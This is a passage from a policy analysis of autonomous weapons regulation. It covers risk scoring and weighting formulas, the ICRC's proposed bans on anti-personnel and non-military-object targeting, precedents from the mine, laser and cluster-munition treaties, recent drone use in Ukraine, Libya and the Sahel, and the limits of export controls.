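Every calculation for the example munition relies on an error rate that engineers measured before the war. GC REAIM lists brittleness among the common limits of machine learning. A system may perform badly on inputs unlike its training data, and may behave unpredictably even when the data were good. An enemy will also try to cause such failures. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) accepts that AI may create safety risks that are hard to quantify, and wants safety cases to include the uncertainty in any estimate of them.

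JSP 936 addresses this problem by requiring monitoring during use, but strikes are a slow and terrible way to discover errors. Suppose the munition's error rate rises from 1% to 3% in an area with 50 civilian vehicles and ten targets. The share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles then rises from 5% to 14%. After 20 strikes, an army would expect to have hit about one civilian vehicle at the 1% error rate and about three at 3%. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and investigators may not be able to reach the wreckage to count the civilian vehicles.

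An army could learn more by flying the munition unarmed over the area first and having people check its matches. This would take time and might alert the enemy, but it would test the software against local vehicles, dust and light. A graded rule could require such flights for high-risk uses and let officers skip them for low-risk ones.

### A scoring scheme with invented weights

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, offer a useful test of risk scoring because they publish every number. They score the degree of human control over software that chooses its own targets in computer networks. Each system gets between 0 and 1 on five measures, which they combine with weights:

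- how well the state understands the system (0.25)
- how well it can predict the system's actions (0.25)
- whether it can override them (0.30)
- how much time it has to intervene (0.10)
- whether it can audit them afterwards (0.10)

The pass mark depends on two further numbers. One is the probability π that the most civilian-like target is in fact civilian, and the other is *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With the weights above, the pass mark is:

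0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*)

The researchers set π at 0.85 and *R* at 15, which gives 0.875. They call the weights and both numbers illustrative, and note that no court has adopted a ratio of 15.

A system can also reach a passing total despite a serious failure on one measure. Suppose it scores a perfect 1 on every measure except override, where it scores 0.6. Its total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.88, so it passes, although the reasoning behind the pass mark implies a minimum of 0.93 on override. Nayak and colleagues point this out and say assessors must also check each measure separately. Assessors would need to do the same for the example munition, because an excellent record of its software's decisions should not make up for failing to find out how many civilian vehicles are on the road.

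Eleven real cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, so all of them failed. A hypothetical defensive system with good safeguards scored 0.91 and passed. Three instances of a language model then scored the same cases without seeing the original results. All the real operations failed again, with lower scores, and this time the hypothetical system failed too, at 0.80 to 0.82. The three raters agreed closely, perhaps partly because they were copies of one model and not a panel of human experts.

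This supports using scores to reject weapons more readily than to approve them. A system that fails badly under many reasonable weights is probably dangerous, but one that barely passes may fail when someone else does the scoring. The treaty wording that the researchers propose would make a passing score part of a state's defence against responsibility for harm, which would give governments a reason to choose assessors who are likely to pass their weapons.

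Defenders of scoring can fairly reply that officials weigh the same things when they don't write down numbers. If officials judge a munition "safe enough" without explanation, outsiders can't challenge the weights behind that judgement. Publishing the numbers exposed the flaws in this scheme, which is a good reason to publish them, but it doesn't make the total trustworthy.

### Trading civilian lives against military gain

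A risk rating doesn't determine how much risk people should accept. For that, Blanchard and colleagues turn to risk appetite, the amount of risk a community will take to reach its aims. They suggest a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *w*₁) / (*C* × *w*₂)

*I* is how far the weapon interferes with a legal principle, such as distinction, and *C* is how important the military purpose is in that situation. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the general value people attach to the principle and to the purpose. A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours using the weapon.

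The researchers assign no numbers because any choice could seem arbitrary, but an example shows what the formula would allow. Suppose the two weights are equal, the interference scores 4 and the military purpose scores 2. The result is 2, so the principle prevails. If the government then decides that the war is going badly and raises the score for military purpose to 16, the result falls to 0.25 and the weapon prevails, although the danger to civilians is the same. The government that wants to attack would have the most influence over that score, but the people in the search area would bear the risk.

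Under the IHL rule of proportionality, armies must weigh incidental civilian harm against military advantage, but the rule of distinction forbids them to aim at civilians however much they would gain. Regulators could still use the formula to decide how many safeguards a fallible weapon needs, as long as they required every use to comply with distinction regardless of the military advantage.

Choosing the community is harder. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, but admit that a global community is difficult to define for this purpose. States could avoid part of the problem by agreeing only on a ceiling, such as the highest civilian share they would tolerate for an unsupervised weapon, and letting each government set a stricter limit. But a published ceiling of 5% might look like permission to kill civilians up to that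 rate.

### Does grading leave room for absolute limits?

Campaigners worry that risk language makes every weapon negotiable. JSP 936 gives this fear some support. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence declines to list unacceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The Ministry accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could find an acceptable way to deliver it.

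But grading can include prohibitions. JSP 936 forbids using AI where problems with assuring it create too much risk, and Blanchard and colleagues allow complete prohibition at the top of their scale. They also reasonably object to some absolute rules. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but predictability is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough. A very unpredictable system that could do almost no damage might be acceptable.

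Rules can be graded by risk and still require human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini already vary the required level of control with the weapon and its surroundings, and JSP 936 describes its policy as grounded in meaningful human control. In such combinations, the risk estimate determines how much a person must do, and the control requirement makes someone responsible for the estimate.

But a prohibition based on a risk estimate holds only while the estimate stays high. If engineers cut a weapon's error rate to a tenth, it might move from the forbidden tier to a permitted one. That is the right outcome if the only objection was that the weapon hit the wrong targets. It does not address the objection that a machine should never select a human being to kill, however accurate it is. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) therefore proposed prohibiting certain kinds of system outright, including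 those that use sensors to target people, and constraining the rest. Risk grading could set those constraints.

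## Would banning certain autonomous weapons work better than requiring control?

Some objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on how often the weapons err. A ban can meet those objections because it prohibits weapons based on what they attack or how they work, regardless of what the person who launches them knows or does. The ICRC has made the most detailed proposal. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the ICRC seeks to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, and those that target people directly.

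A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would add little to the Geneva text, which already prohibits using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, but a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons would be new.

### What the ICRC proposed in August 2026

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding two provisions to the July draft. One would prohibit states from developing or using any autonomous weapon that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact". The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same phrase to define them. The prohibition would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way, such as a drone that recognises a human shape from far away.

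The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The Geneva drafters included a similar limit in earlier versions but had deleted it by July.

The ICRC does not expect these two provisions to be enough, and wants human control as well as bans. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it also calls for limits on how long, how widely and how often a weapon may attack, and for people to supervise it and switch it off where feasible. It would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. In a December blog post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), it was still pressing for the ban on targeting people.

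### Surrender, wounds and policing

In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon, because nobody can judge the attack's lawfulness after that. The user therefore has to assess every possible strike in advance. This is feasible when the target is a warship, which will still be a warship two hours later, but a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound.

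States don't agree on what signals surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Civilians are no easier to classify, because someone who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft, but someone who steals them to sell is not.

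The problem grows when an army uses many weapons at once. Suppose 40 small munitions each hit a different soldier in a group of 100, with an even chance of killing or wounding. That leaves 20 dead, 20 wounded and 60 unhurt. If the software cannot tell the wounded from the fit, a quarter of the strikes in a second wave of 40 will hit someone already wounded. In a third wave the share will be about 45%, assuming a second hit always kills. Software better at finding human shapes would not help, because it would find the wounded too. The ICRC warns that attacks like this could violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

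The law protects people whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight. Artillery also kills wounded soldiers, and a shell cannot detect surrender, but a gun crew firing at a distant trench may have no way to know that someone in it has given up. A munition that uses a camera to target one person may record that person raising their hands and strike anyway, so it makes sense to expect more of it.

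The ICRC's legal argument still depends partly on a prediction about what software will be able to do. Engineers might train a weapon to recognise raised hands and to hold its fire in unclear cases, and the ICRC says only that lawful use against people is "difficult to envisage". The argument therefore supports a ban now better than a permanent one.

A ban on development would also have effects outside war. An army that owned drones for hunting people could lend them to an interior ministry, whose police may use force only as a last resort. Human Rights Watch argues that such weapons could not easily distinguish peaceful protesters from violent ones, and that the threat of them alone could keep people from protesting. The ICRC adds that armed groups might acquire or modify them. A rule on how armies exercise control in wartime would do little to address these risks.

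### Why tanks but not trucks

Under IHL, an object can become a military objective through its location, purpose or use as well as its nature. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front, but not after it has dropped them off and returned to its ordinary route. A munition searching for that type of bus would recognise it equally well in both cases, so it could attack the bus after it had returned to civilian use. Restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, removes this source of error because a tank does not switch between military and civilian use.

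Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the sound and shape of a military submarine with one that targets utility trucks used by enemy soldiers. The first is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but the second could attack families fleeing the fighting in the same kind of truck.

The restriction would also close a gap in the ban on targeting people. An army could program a munition to attack motorcycles and claim that it was targeting machines, when the real targets were the riders. Motorcycles are not military by nature, so the restriction would prohibit this even if lawyers disagreed about whether the ban did.

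States would object that such a ban could put them at a military disadvantage. An army with tanks could hardly use autonomous weapons against an enemy that travels in pickup trucks, but the enemy could use them against the tanks. Small drones would also be hard to classify, because the same commercial quadcopter can carry a grenade or a farmer's camera. An automatic defence against drones might need a human decision each time it fires, or the treaty might need a clause specifying which drones count as military.

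### Does it matter whether a machine or a person decides?

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that campaigners should rely less on the danger to civilians. They point out that an argument that machines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians loses its force if engineers solve the problem. It also implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares everyone else.

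They base their case on human dignity instead. They cite the German constitution, which declares dignity inviolable and, as they read it, prohibits treating people as objects or as means to an end. A weapon that selects a person to kill reduces that person to a data point, without any understanding of what it means to take a life. On this view, this is equally wrong whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian, and however accurate the weapon is.

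The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC took a similar position in a joint appeal. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes their description of machines targeting humans as "a moral line that we must not cross". Pope Leo XIV criticised the delegation of force to machines in May 2026, according to *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on an ICRC blog. Its author warns that the people least able to make autonomous weapons, or to defend themselves against them, will suffer most.

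Rosert and Sauer argue that how people are killed matters even though the victim is dead either way, because a death nobody decided on is arbitrary and strips the victim of the right to be recognised as human. The victim may never know the difference, but people can wrong someone who is unaware of it, as they do when they mutilate a corpse. Artillery is a harder case for this argument, because a gun crew gives no more individual thought to a soldier it never saw than the crew of a munition that searches for its own targets would.

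Their other answer is that if no soldier has to live with having killed, the society that does the killing may lose touch with democratic and humanitarian norms. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and it would apply to some degree to other ways of killing from a distance.

Critics also ask what a ban would mean for civilians if autonomous weapons killed fewer of them. Suppose an army could clear a position by shelling it, which would kill eight civilians, or by sending munitions that target individual soldiers, which would kill two. If the dignity rule is absolute, the army may not send the munitions, and if it shells the position instead, six more civilians die. A defender of the rule has to accept that result or show that such cases will be too rare to justify an exception.

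The ICRC (2026) replies that civilians have not fared better in the most technologically sophisticated recent wars. This is a good reason to distrust promises of clean warfare, but it doesn't show whether older weapons would have killed more civilians in those wars, because commanders' choices also affect how many die. GC REAIM found little empirical evidence that AI targeting reduces civilian harm, so the six lives saved in the example remain hypothetical.

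Dignity also doesn't fully justify the ICRC's line between targeting people and targeting objects such as tanks. A munition that selects a tank usually kills the crew, and nobody has given their deaths any more thought than those of soldiers targeted on foot. If dignity forbids letting a machine choose whom to kill, it should protect the crew too. The distinction makes more sense as a legal judgement about which targets software can classify reliably. Rosert and Sauer go further than the ICRC's ban and call for a strict form of human control, in which humans make every decision about life and death on the battlefield.

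### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

Three existing treaties ban particular weapons while leaving related ones legal:

| Treaty | What it bans | What it leaves legal | Largest military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently | Range-finders and lasers that damage equipment | The United States, Russia and China joined |
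| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them | Anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by command | All three stayed out |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions | Some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which finds a single object | All three stayed out |

The laser ban is the ICRC's favourite precedent because states adopted it before armies had used the weapons widely. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, but Britain and the United States would accept only a ban on weapons designed to blind permanently, so states settled on the narrower ban to reach agreement. Agreement was also easier because people could readily imagine the injury and armies saw little military need for the weapon.

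Anti-personnel autonomous weapons lack that last advantage. A cheap munition that could find infantry without a radio link would be useful to almost any army whose signals are being jammed. Banning these weapons early would avoid taking them away from soldiers who depend on them, but armies would still have reasons to want them.

Mines are a better precedent for choosing a ban over rules on use. States first tried to regulate them through a 1980 protocol to the CCW and a stricter one in 1996, which required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. Most governments concluded that these rules would not protect civilians enough, and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines completely. The rules resembled those the Geneva drafters now propose for autonomous weapons. But mines do much of their harm years after the soldiers who laid them have left, which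 a munition with a reliable two-hour limit cannot do.

The 2008 cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with only a few submunitions if each one detects and engages a "single target object" and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC counts munitions that use sensors in this way as autonomous weapons. Governments therefore treated a weapon that found its own target vehicle as safer than one that scattered bomblets over a field. All three treaties are compatible with the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous attacks on people and restrict those on objects.

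### The withdrawals from the mine ban

For years the mine ban influenced even countries that had not joined it. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists the United States, China, India and Israel among the military powers outside the treaty. Yet *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. It did not transfer any until 2024, when the Biden administration offered some to Ukraine.

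Several of Russia's neighbours then left the landmine ban treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal, citing growing threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland joined them. According to the demining charity MAG, the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, and Finland was due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to produce new mines.

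No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost as many as five parties before, though they were only 3% of the 166. The treaty bars countries from withdrawing while they are in an armed conflict, so Ukraine instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other parties answered that the treaty doesn't allow this. In December the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that would let American commanders use anti-personnel mines anywhere in the world, provided the mines do not stay active indefinitely.

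Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The withdrawals can hardly have caused the increase, because three took effect five days before the end of the year and the other two after it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to the civil war in Myanmar and to Syria.

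The withdrawals do show that a ban is weakest when a country's likely enemy keeps the weapon. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they decided that they could not safely give up anti-personnel mines while Russia kept them. Yet Tollefsen and Evans argue, in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, that technology and the realities of modern war have greatly reduced the mines' relevance. Both work for the ICRC, which opposes the mines, but if they are right, a ban on a more effective weapon would come under greater pressure.

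The exits also show an advantage of a clear ban, because each government had to announce its decision publicly, give six months' notice and face criticism from the other parties. A government that found a duty of "context-appropriate" control inconvenient could stay in the treaty and quietly reinterpret "appropriate". Other states might not find out until a war, if at all.

### Can a treaty ban a function?

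Rosert and Sauer doubt that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions are good models for autonomous weapons. Those campaigns succeeded by portraying a weapon as unable to tell a soldier from a civilian, but better software might make that claim untrue of autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer also argue that autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and that soldiers can use for some tasks and switch off for others. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. It also leaves no characteristic injury, whereas photographs of people who had lost limbs to mines helped persuade governments. They would therefore write a positive duty of human control into law instead of banning a category of weapons.

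This is a strong objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons. It is less effective against the ICRC's proposal, which depends on what sets the weapon off. The mine ban already makes this kind of distinction. It prohibits an explosive charge that goes off when a person touches a tripwire, but allows the same charge if a soldier has to fire it by command. Governments could agree on that distinction because they understood it and could see the tripwire. They could also count and destroy their stockpiled mines, which they cannot do with a target profile.

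### Checking a target profile

Suppose an inspector visits a depot that holds 1,000 small munitions whose software recognises only armoured vehicles. They all comply with the ban. A week later the army uploads a new profile, and the same munitions can target infantry. The ban would not have required the army to destroy them before the update, because they were legal at the time.

A weapon's hardware gives some evidence of its intended targets. A munition with a tiny warhead that scatters fragments is not much use against a tank, so if a state bought thousands of them and called them anti-vehicle weapons, others would have reason to doubt it. But an army may have good reasons for choosing a general-purpose warhead, and remote pilots can lawfully use the same munition against soldiers.

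Reading the software would only partly help an inspector, because a munition designed to avoid people has to recognise them, just as one designed to attack them does. A single setting might determine whether the munition holds fire or attacks when it detects a person. The inspector would have to find and check that setting, and the army could change it afterwards, as it could any software limit.

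The ICRC's wording, "designed or used", helps with part of this problem, because a state would break the rule by using a munition against people even if its maker had built it for tanks. The alternative would be to ban every weapon capable of targeting people, following the wording of the Geneva characterisation. That ban would be harder to evade, but it would cover almost any munition with a camera and replaceable software, and few armies would accept it. Negotiators faced much the same choice in 1995, when they banned only lasers designed to blind.

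Investigators would mostly have to prove a violation after an attack. If they recovered an unexploded munition, they could check it for a profile of a person and for records of what triggered the dive. These facts would be easier to establish than whether an operator had paid attention, so a ban has an advantage over a control rule after a violation. An accused government could still claim that a human had selected the victim over a radio link. If that was true, the munition would not have acted as an autonomous weapon and the ban would not apply.

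That defence makes the ban depend on human control after all. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would leave a system like Lavender legal, because a human approves each target. Without a standard for that approval, an army could comply with the ban by having an operator press a button for each soldier the software found.

States that defend a long land border might also refuse the ban. The United States stayed out of the mine treaty because it considered mines necessary on the Korean peninsula, and a gun that automatically fired at anyone crossing an empty strip would do a similar job. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit the gun even if no civilian could get near it. An exception for closed military zones would attract more states, but it would mean giving up the principle that a machine should never select a person to kill.

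### What the ban would mean for the example munition

The example munition would remain legal under both provisions the ICRC proposed in August. Its target profile represents an armoured vehicle, which is military by nature, and nobody on foot is supposed to trigger it. It would probably kill the vehicle's crew, but the ban concerns only what the weapon responds to.

If the army replaced the profile with one for soldiers carrying rifles, the munition would immediately become illegal. Better testing, a vigilant commander or an area without civilians would not make it legal. A requirement of human control on the broad reading might permit that version in an empty battle zone, so the ban is clearly stricter here. A version that searched for lorries the enemy had requisitioned would violate the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

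Neither provision would reduce the original munition's one in three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, because both concern the intended target and the danger comes from mistakes. The ICRC would address those mistakes through limits on use. In its view, launching a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. About five false matches are expected among the 500 civilian vehicles, so the launch is already unlawful on this reading.

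With 50 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%, and with five it is about 5%. Lawyers could disagree about whether a commander should "reasonably" expect a mistake at those levels. The ICRC's proposed treaty would avoid the argument by allowing the munition only where there were no civilian vehicles. The crew would still have to find out whether the road was clear of them and likely to stay clear for two hours.

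## Can the spread of autonomous weapons be controlled?

Rules on control, legal review, risk and types of target work only if an army wants to obey them. An armed group that bombs markets will not count the civilian vehicles on a road before it launches a munition, and a government that shoots at protesters will not restrict its drones to tanks. Some people therefore think it matters more who obtains autonomous weapons than how a responsible army uses them. Under this frame, governments regulate the sale of weapons, parts and software. The report adopted in Geneva in September 2026 does not cover transfers, an omission Armenia regretted.

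In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) warns that people can already turn a camera drone into an autonomous weapon with open-source AI and a small onboard computer. He thinks the software will inevitably spread around the world once someone has adapted it to kill. Business Standard reports that, according to UN agencies, terrorists gain an advantage from having fewer legal constraints.

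Even a group that aimed only at military vehicles would probably have worse software than an army. If its copy of the example munition recognised 80% of armoured vehicles and mistook 5% of civilian ones for targets, it would make eight correct matches and 25 false ones in the example area. Civilian vehicles would make up 76% of its matches, compared with 34% for the original.

### Autonomy in the drones over Ukraine

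Most of the AI in Ukrainian and Russian drones works only at the end of the flight. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for about the last 500 metres, according to Forces News' *Ukraine winning AI drones race and willing share UK*. This is called terminal guidance, and it lets the drone hit its target even if jamming cuts the radio link. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes how Ukraine used it in June 2025, when it attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones. A weapon with terminal guidance is not autonomous in the standard sense, because a person has selected the target.

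Terminal guidance spread quickly. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* lists more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against enemy targets and more than 200 Ukrainian companies making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants the technology on every drone at the front and says that a human operator makes the final decision to attack.

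Armies want this software because it makes drones much more effective. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit would need fewer than two, and its pilots would need less skill.

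A drone with terminal guidance already has the camera, the computer and much of the software it would need to choose a target by itself. Russia appears to have given a drone that ability. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that its operators had sent it towards a particular gas station, where it was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall and exploded before it got there.

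Investigators found no antennas on the drones that struck the city, but they did find Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers and code listing the kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, although Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other drones. The evidence that Russia is testing such weapons is therefore strong, though it is slightly weaker for this particular drone.

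It is less clear that the software made a mistake about a target. The drone hit a wall, so the deaths may have resulted from poor navigation. A Russian lawyer could argue that the drone falls outside the Geneva characterisation, because people had chosen the gas station as the specific target and left the machine to choose only where to hit it. Better human control would probably not have saved the victims. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has deliberately aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks, so the people in control had chosen to attack a civilian site.

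### The disputed Libyan case

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, during an offensive a year earlier, forces of Libya's UN-backed government had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack quadcopter. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Some newspapers concluded that machines might have autonomously hunted people down for the first time.

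The panel's text supports less than that. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone. Nor did the panel establish that any attack took place without a radio link. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the experts worked mostly from a distance, relying on witnesses and social media. It is hard to see how they could have known, without equipment to intercept the drones' signals, that nobody was flying them.

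The Turkish side denied the story. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack, according to The EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, issued a similar denial but accepted that autonomous attack was technically possible, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both men had an obvious interest in denying the story, but what they said is compatible with the evidence.

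Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports two outside opinions. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had "heavily implied" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously, but that we don't know whether it did. Kallenborn also observed that the drone would look the same either way, so the question may never be answered.

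There is much stronger evidence that the weapon reached Libya than of what it did there. A UN arms embargo binding on every state had covered the country since 2011, but it failed because a capable supplier wanted one side to win. The panel found that advanced technology from Turkey had been decisive in Haftar's defeat in the west.

### Armed groups and copied designs

Drones have spread much faster than autonomy. The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis* cites conflict data showing 140 drone incidents in 2016 and more than 58,000 in 2025, with most of the later increase coming from the war in Ukraine. Iran delivered its first Shahed attack drones to Russia in August 2022, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. By 2025 Russia was making more than 2,700 a month, and the United States has since copied the design from captured examples. American forces are also buying drones from Ukraine,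 including another 1,320 small attack drones (Safronov, 2026, *U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones*). Most of these weapons need a pilot or fly to fixed coordinates, but the same airframes and factories can be used for versions that choose targets.

In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) counted 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and July 2026. Four groups now operate armed drones there. In March 2026 one of them, the Azawad Liberation Front, sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp in Gao, in northern Mali. There is no evidence that the drones coordinated themselves or selected targets, although people called the attack a swarm.

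Some of these groups have found another way around jamming. Since July 2025 the Front has had drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets a pilot steer without radio. A group with such drones has less need for autonomy, at least over short distances. Modelling also suggests that the groups' main limit is the number of drones they have, not their skill. If so, interrupting supplies could still save lives.

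### What the export regimes cover

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the oldest of the main arrangements and the least suited to this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement in which 35 countries apply common export guidelines. The regime covers only large or long-range drones, whether armed or unarmed.

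The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is meant by Category I, Category II and MTCR controlled missiles* defines Category I systems as those that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. MTCR members should nearly always refuse to export them. Category II systems can fly at least 300 km but carry less, and members decide on those exports case by case. The MTCR does not control complete missiles or drones below both thresholds.

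The example munition flies for two hours, so it would have to average 150 km/h to reach 300 km. A slower version is outside the regime, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains that assessors must consider whether a buyer could trade payload for range. A munition that cruised at 100 km/h would count as Category II if its owner could replace part of the warhead with fuel for a third hour.

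Governments chose these thresholds to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons off missiles. The thresholds don't depend on how a weapon finds its target, so a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one with the same wings and fuel tank get the same treatment.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). Its munitions list includes drones specially designed for military use, whatever their range, so a company in one of its 42 member states would normally need a licence to export the example munition. Its dual-use list includes civilian drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for an hour or more, and some that can fly for half an hour in strong gusts. Many cheap quadcopters fall below those limits. Each government decides for itself which licences to grant, and China, the main source of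 small drones, is not a member.

Only the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, legally requires states to judge a sale by the buyer's likely conduct. A party must refuse a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. Otherwise it must assess the risk that the weapons would contribute to serious violations of IHL or human rights law, and refuse if an "overriding" risk remains despite any safeguards. This test covers sales to abusive governments that would ignore a duty of human control.

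The treaty lists eight categories of weapon and doesn't mention loitering munitions, although the example munition would probably count as a missile if it had enough range. It covers parts only if the exporter supplies them in a form that allows someone to assemble the weapon, so a box of cameras and general-purpose computers would not qualify. The seller's own government assesses the risk, and there is no agreed threshold for an "overriding" risk. The United States and Russia are not parties.

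### Chips, engines and training data

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told *The New York Times* that it sells it to students, developers and startups but not in Russia, and that resellers offer it widely. Another Russian drone, the V2U, contained the same model of computer, a Sony image sensor and an Irish relay, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in the Geran-5, a larger drone. Western governments have spent years trying to keep such electronics out of Russian weapons.

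At $300 each, a thousand of these computers would cost $300,000 and fit in a van. Customs officers are unlikely to find them. The Century Foundation reports that officials inspect about 3.7% of the containers entering US ports and about 1.5% of those entering the European Union. If a smuggler divided a shipment among 20 containers and officers picked containers at random at the American rate, they would have a 53% chance of opening at least one (1 − 0.963^20). On average, though, more than 19 of the 20 would go unopened, and many shipments to armed groups don't pass through Western ports at all.

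Engines are bulkier and harder to make, so they were once a good place to intervene. In 2009 German authorities uncovered a scheme to send Iran about 60 drone engines labelled as jet-ski parts. Chinese factories now make copies of that engine. The Century Foundation's interviewees also described buyers who replace sanctioned front companies faster than officials can find the new ones. About 60% of the parts in the Qasef-2K, a drone that Yemen's Houthi movement assembles, come from China.

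One smuggler, Fadel Zehri, used the identities of a travel agency's customers to place small orders across Europe and Asia. Investigators believe he bought enough components for 1,500 to 2,000 Hezbollah drones. They found the network, but only after one of those drones hit a retirement home in Israel in October 2024.

Controls might work better if China took part. The Century Foundation sees some hope because Gulf states have suffered Iranian drone attacks since February 2026 and China has become more worried about drones at home. In November 2025 the UN Security Council told its experts on Yemen to report on supplies of dual-use components. China and Russia abstained, which let the resolution pass. It requires reporting but does not stop any shipment.

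Software is harder to intercept than engines. Fujimoto and Benz contrast nuclear weapons, which governments developed with huge physical plants, with AI, which private companies and small laboratories develop digitally. Anyone who has a target-recognition program can copy the file. A recovered weapon can also expose its software. Because the Zaporizhzhia computer was not encrypted, investigators could examine its code and see what kinds of targets the drone was meant to attack. Someone else who found it could have reused the code. Encryption would make copying harder, but it would also hide the evidence of how the weapon chose its target.

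Data may be a better point of control. Ukraine has collected five million labelled battlefield frames of tanks, artillery and infantry to train its systems, and it decides which companies may use them. A group without such pictures would struggle to make software that reliably recognises a particular armoured vehicle through smoke or camouflage. But pictures of cars and people are widely available, so restricting military data would do less to stop a group from building a weapon that finds civilians than one that finds tanks.

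### Conditions after the sale

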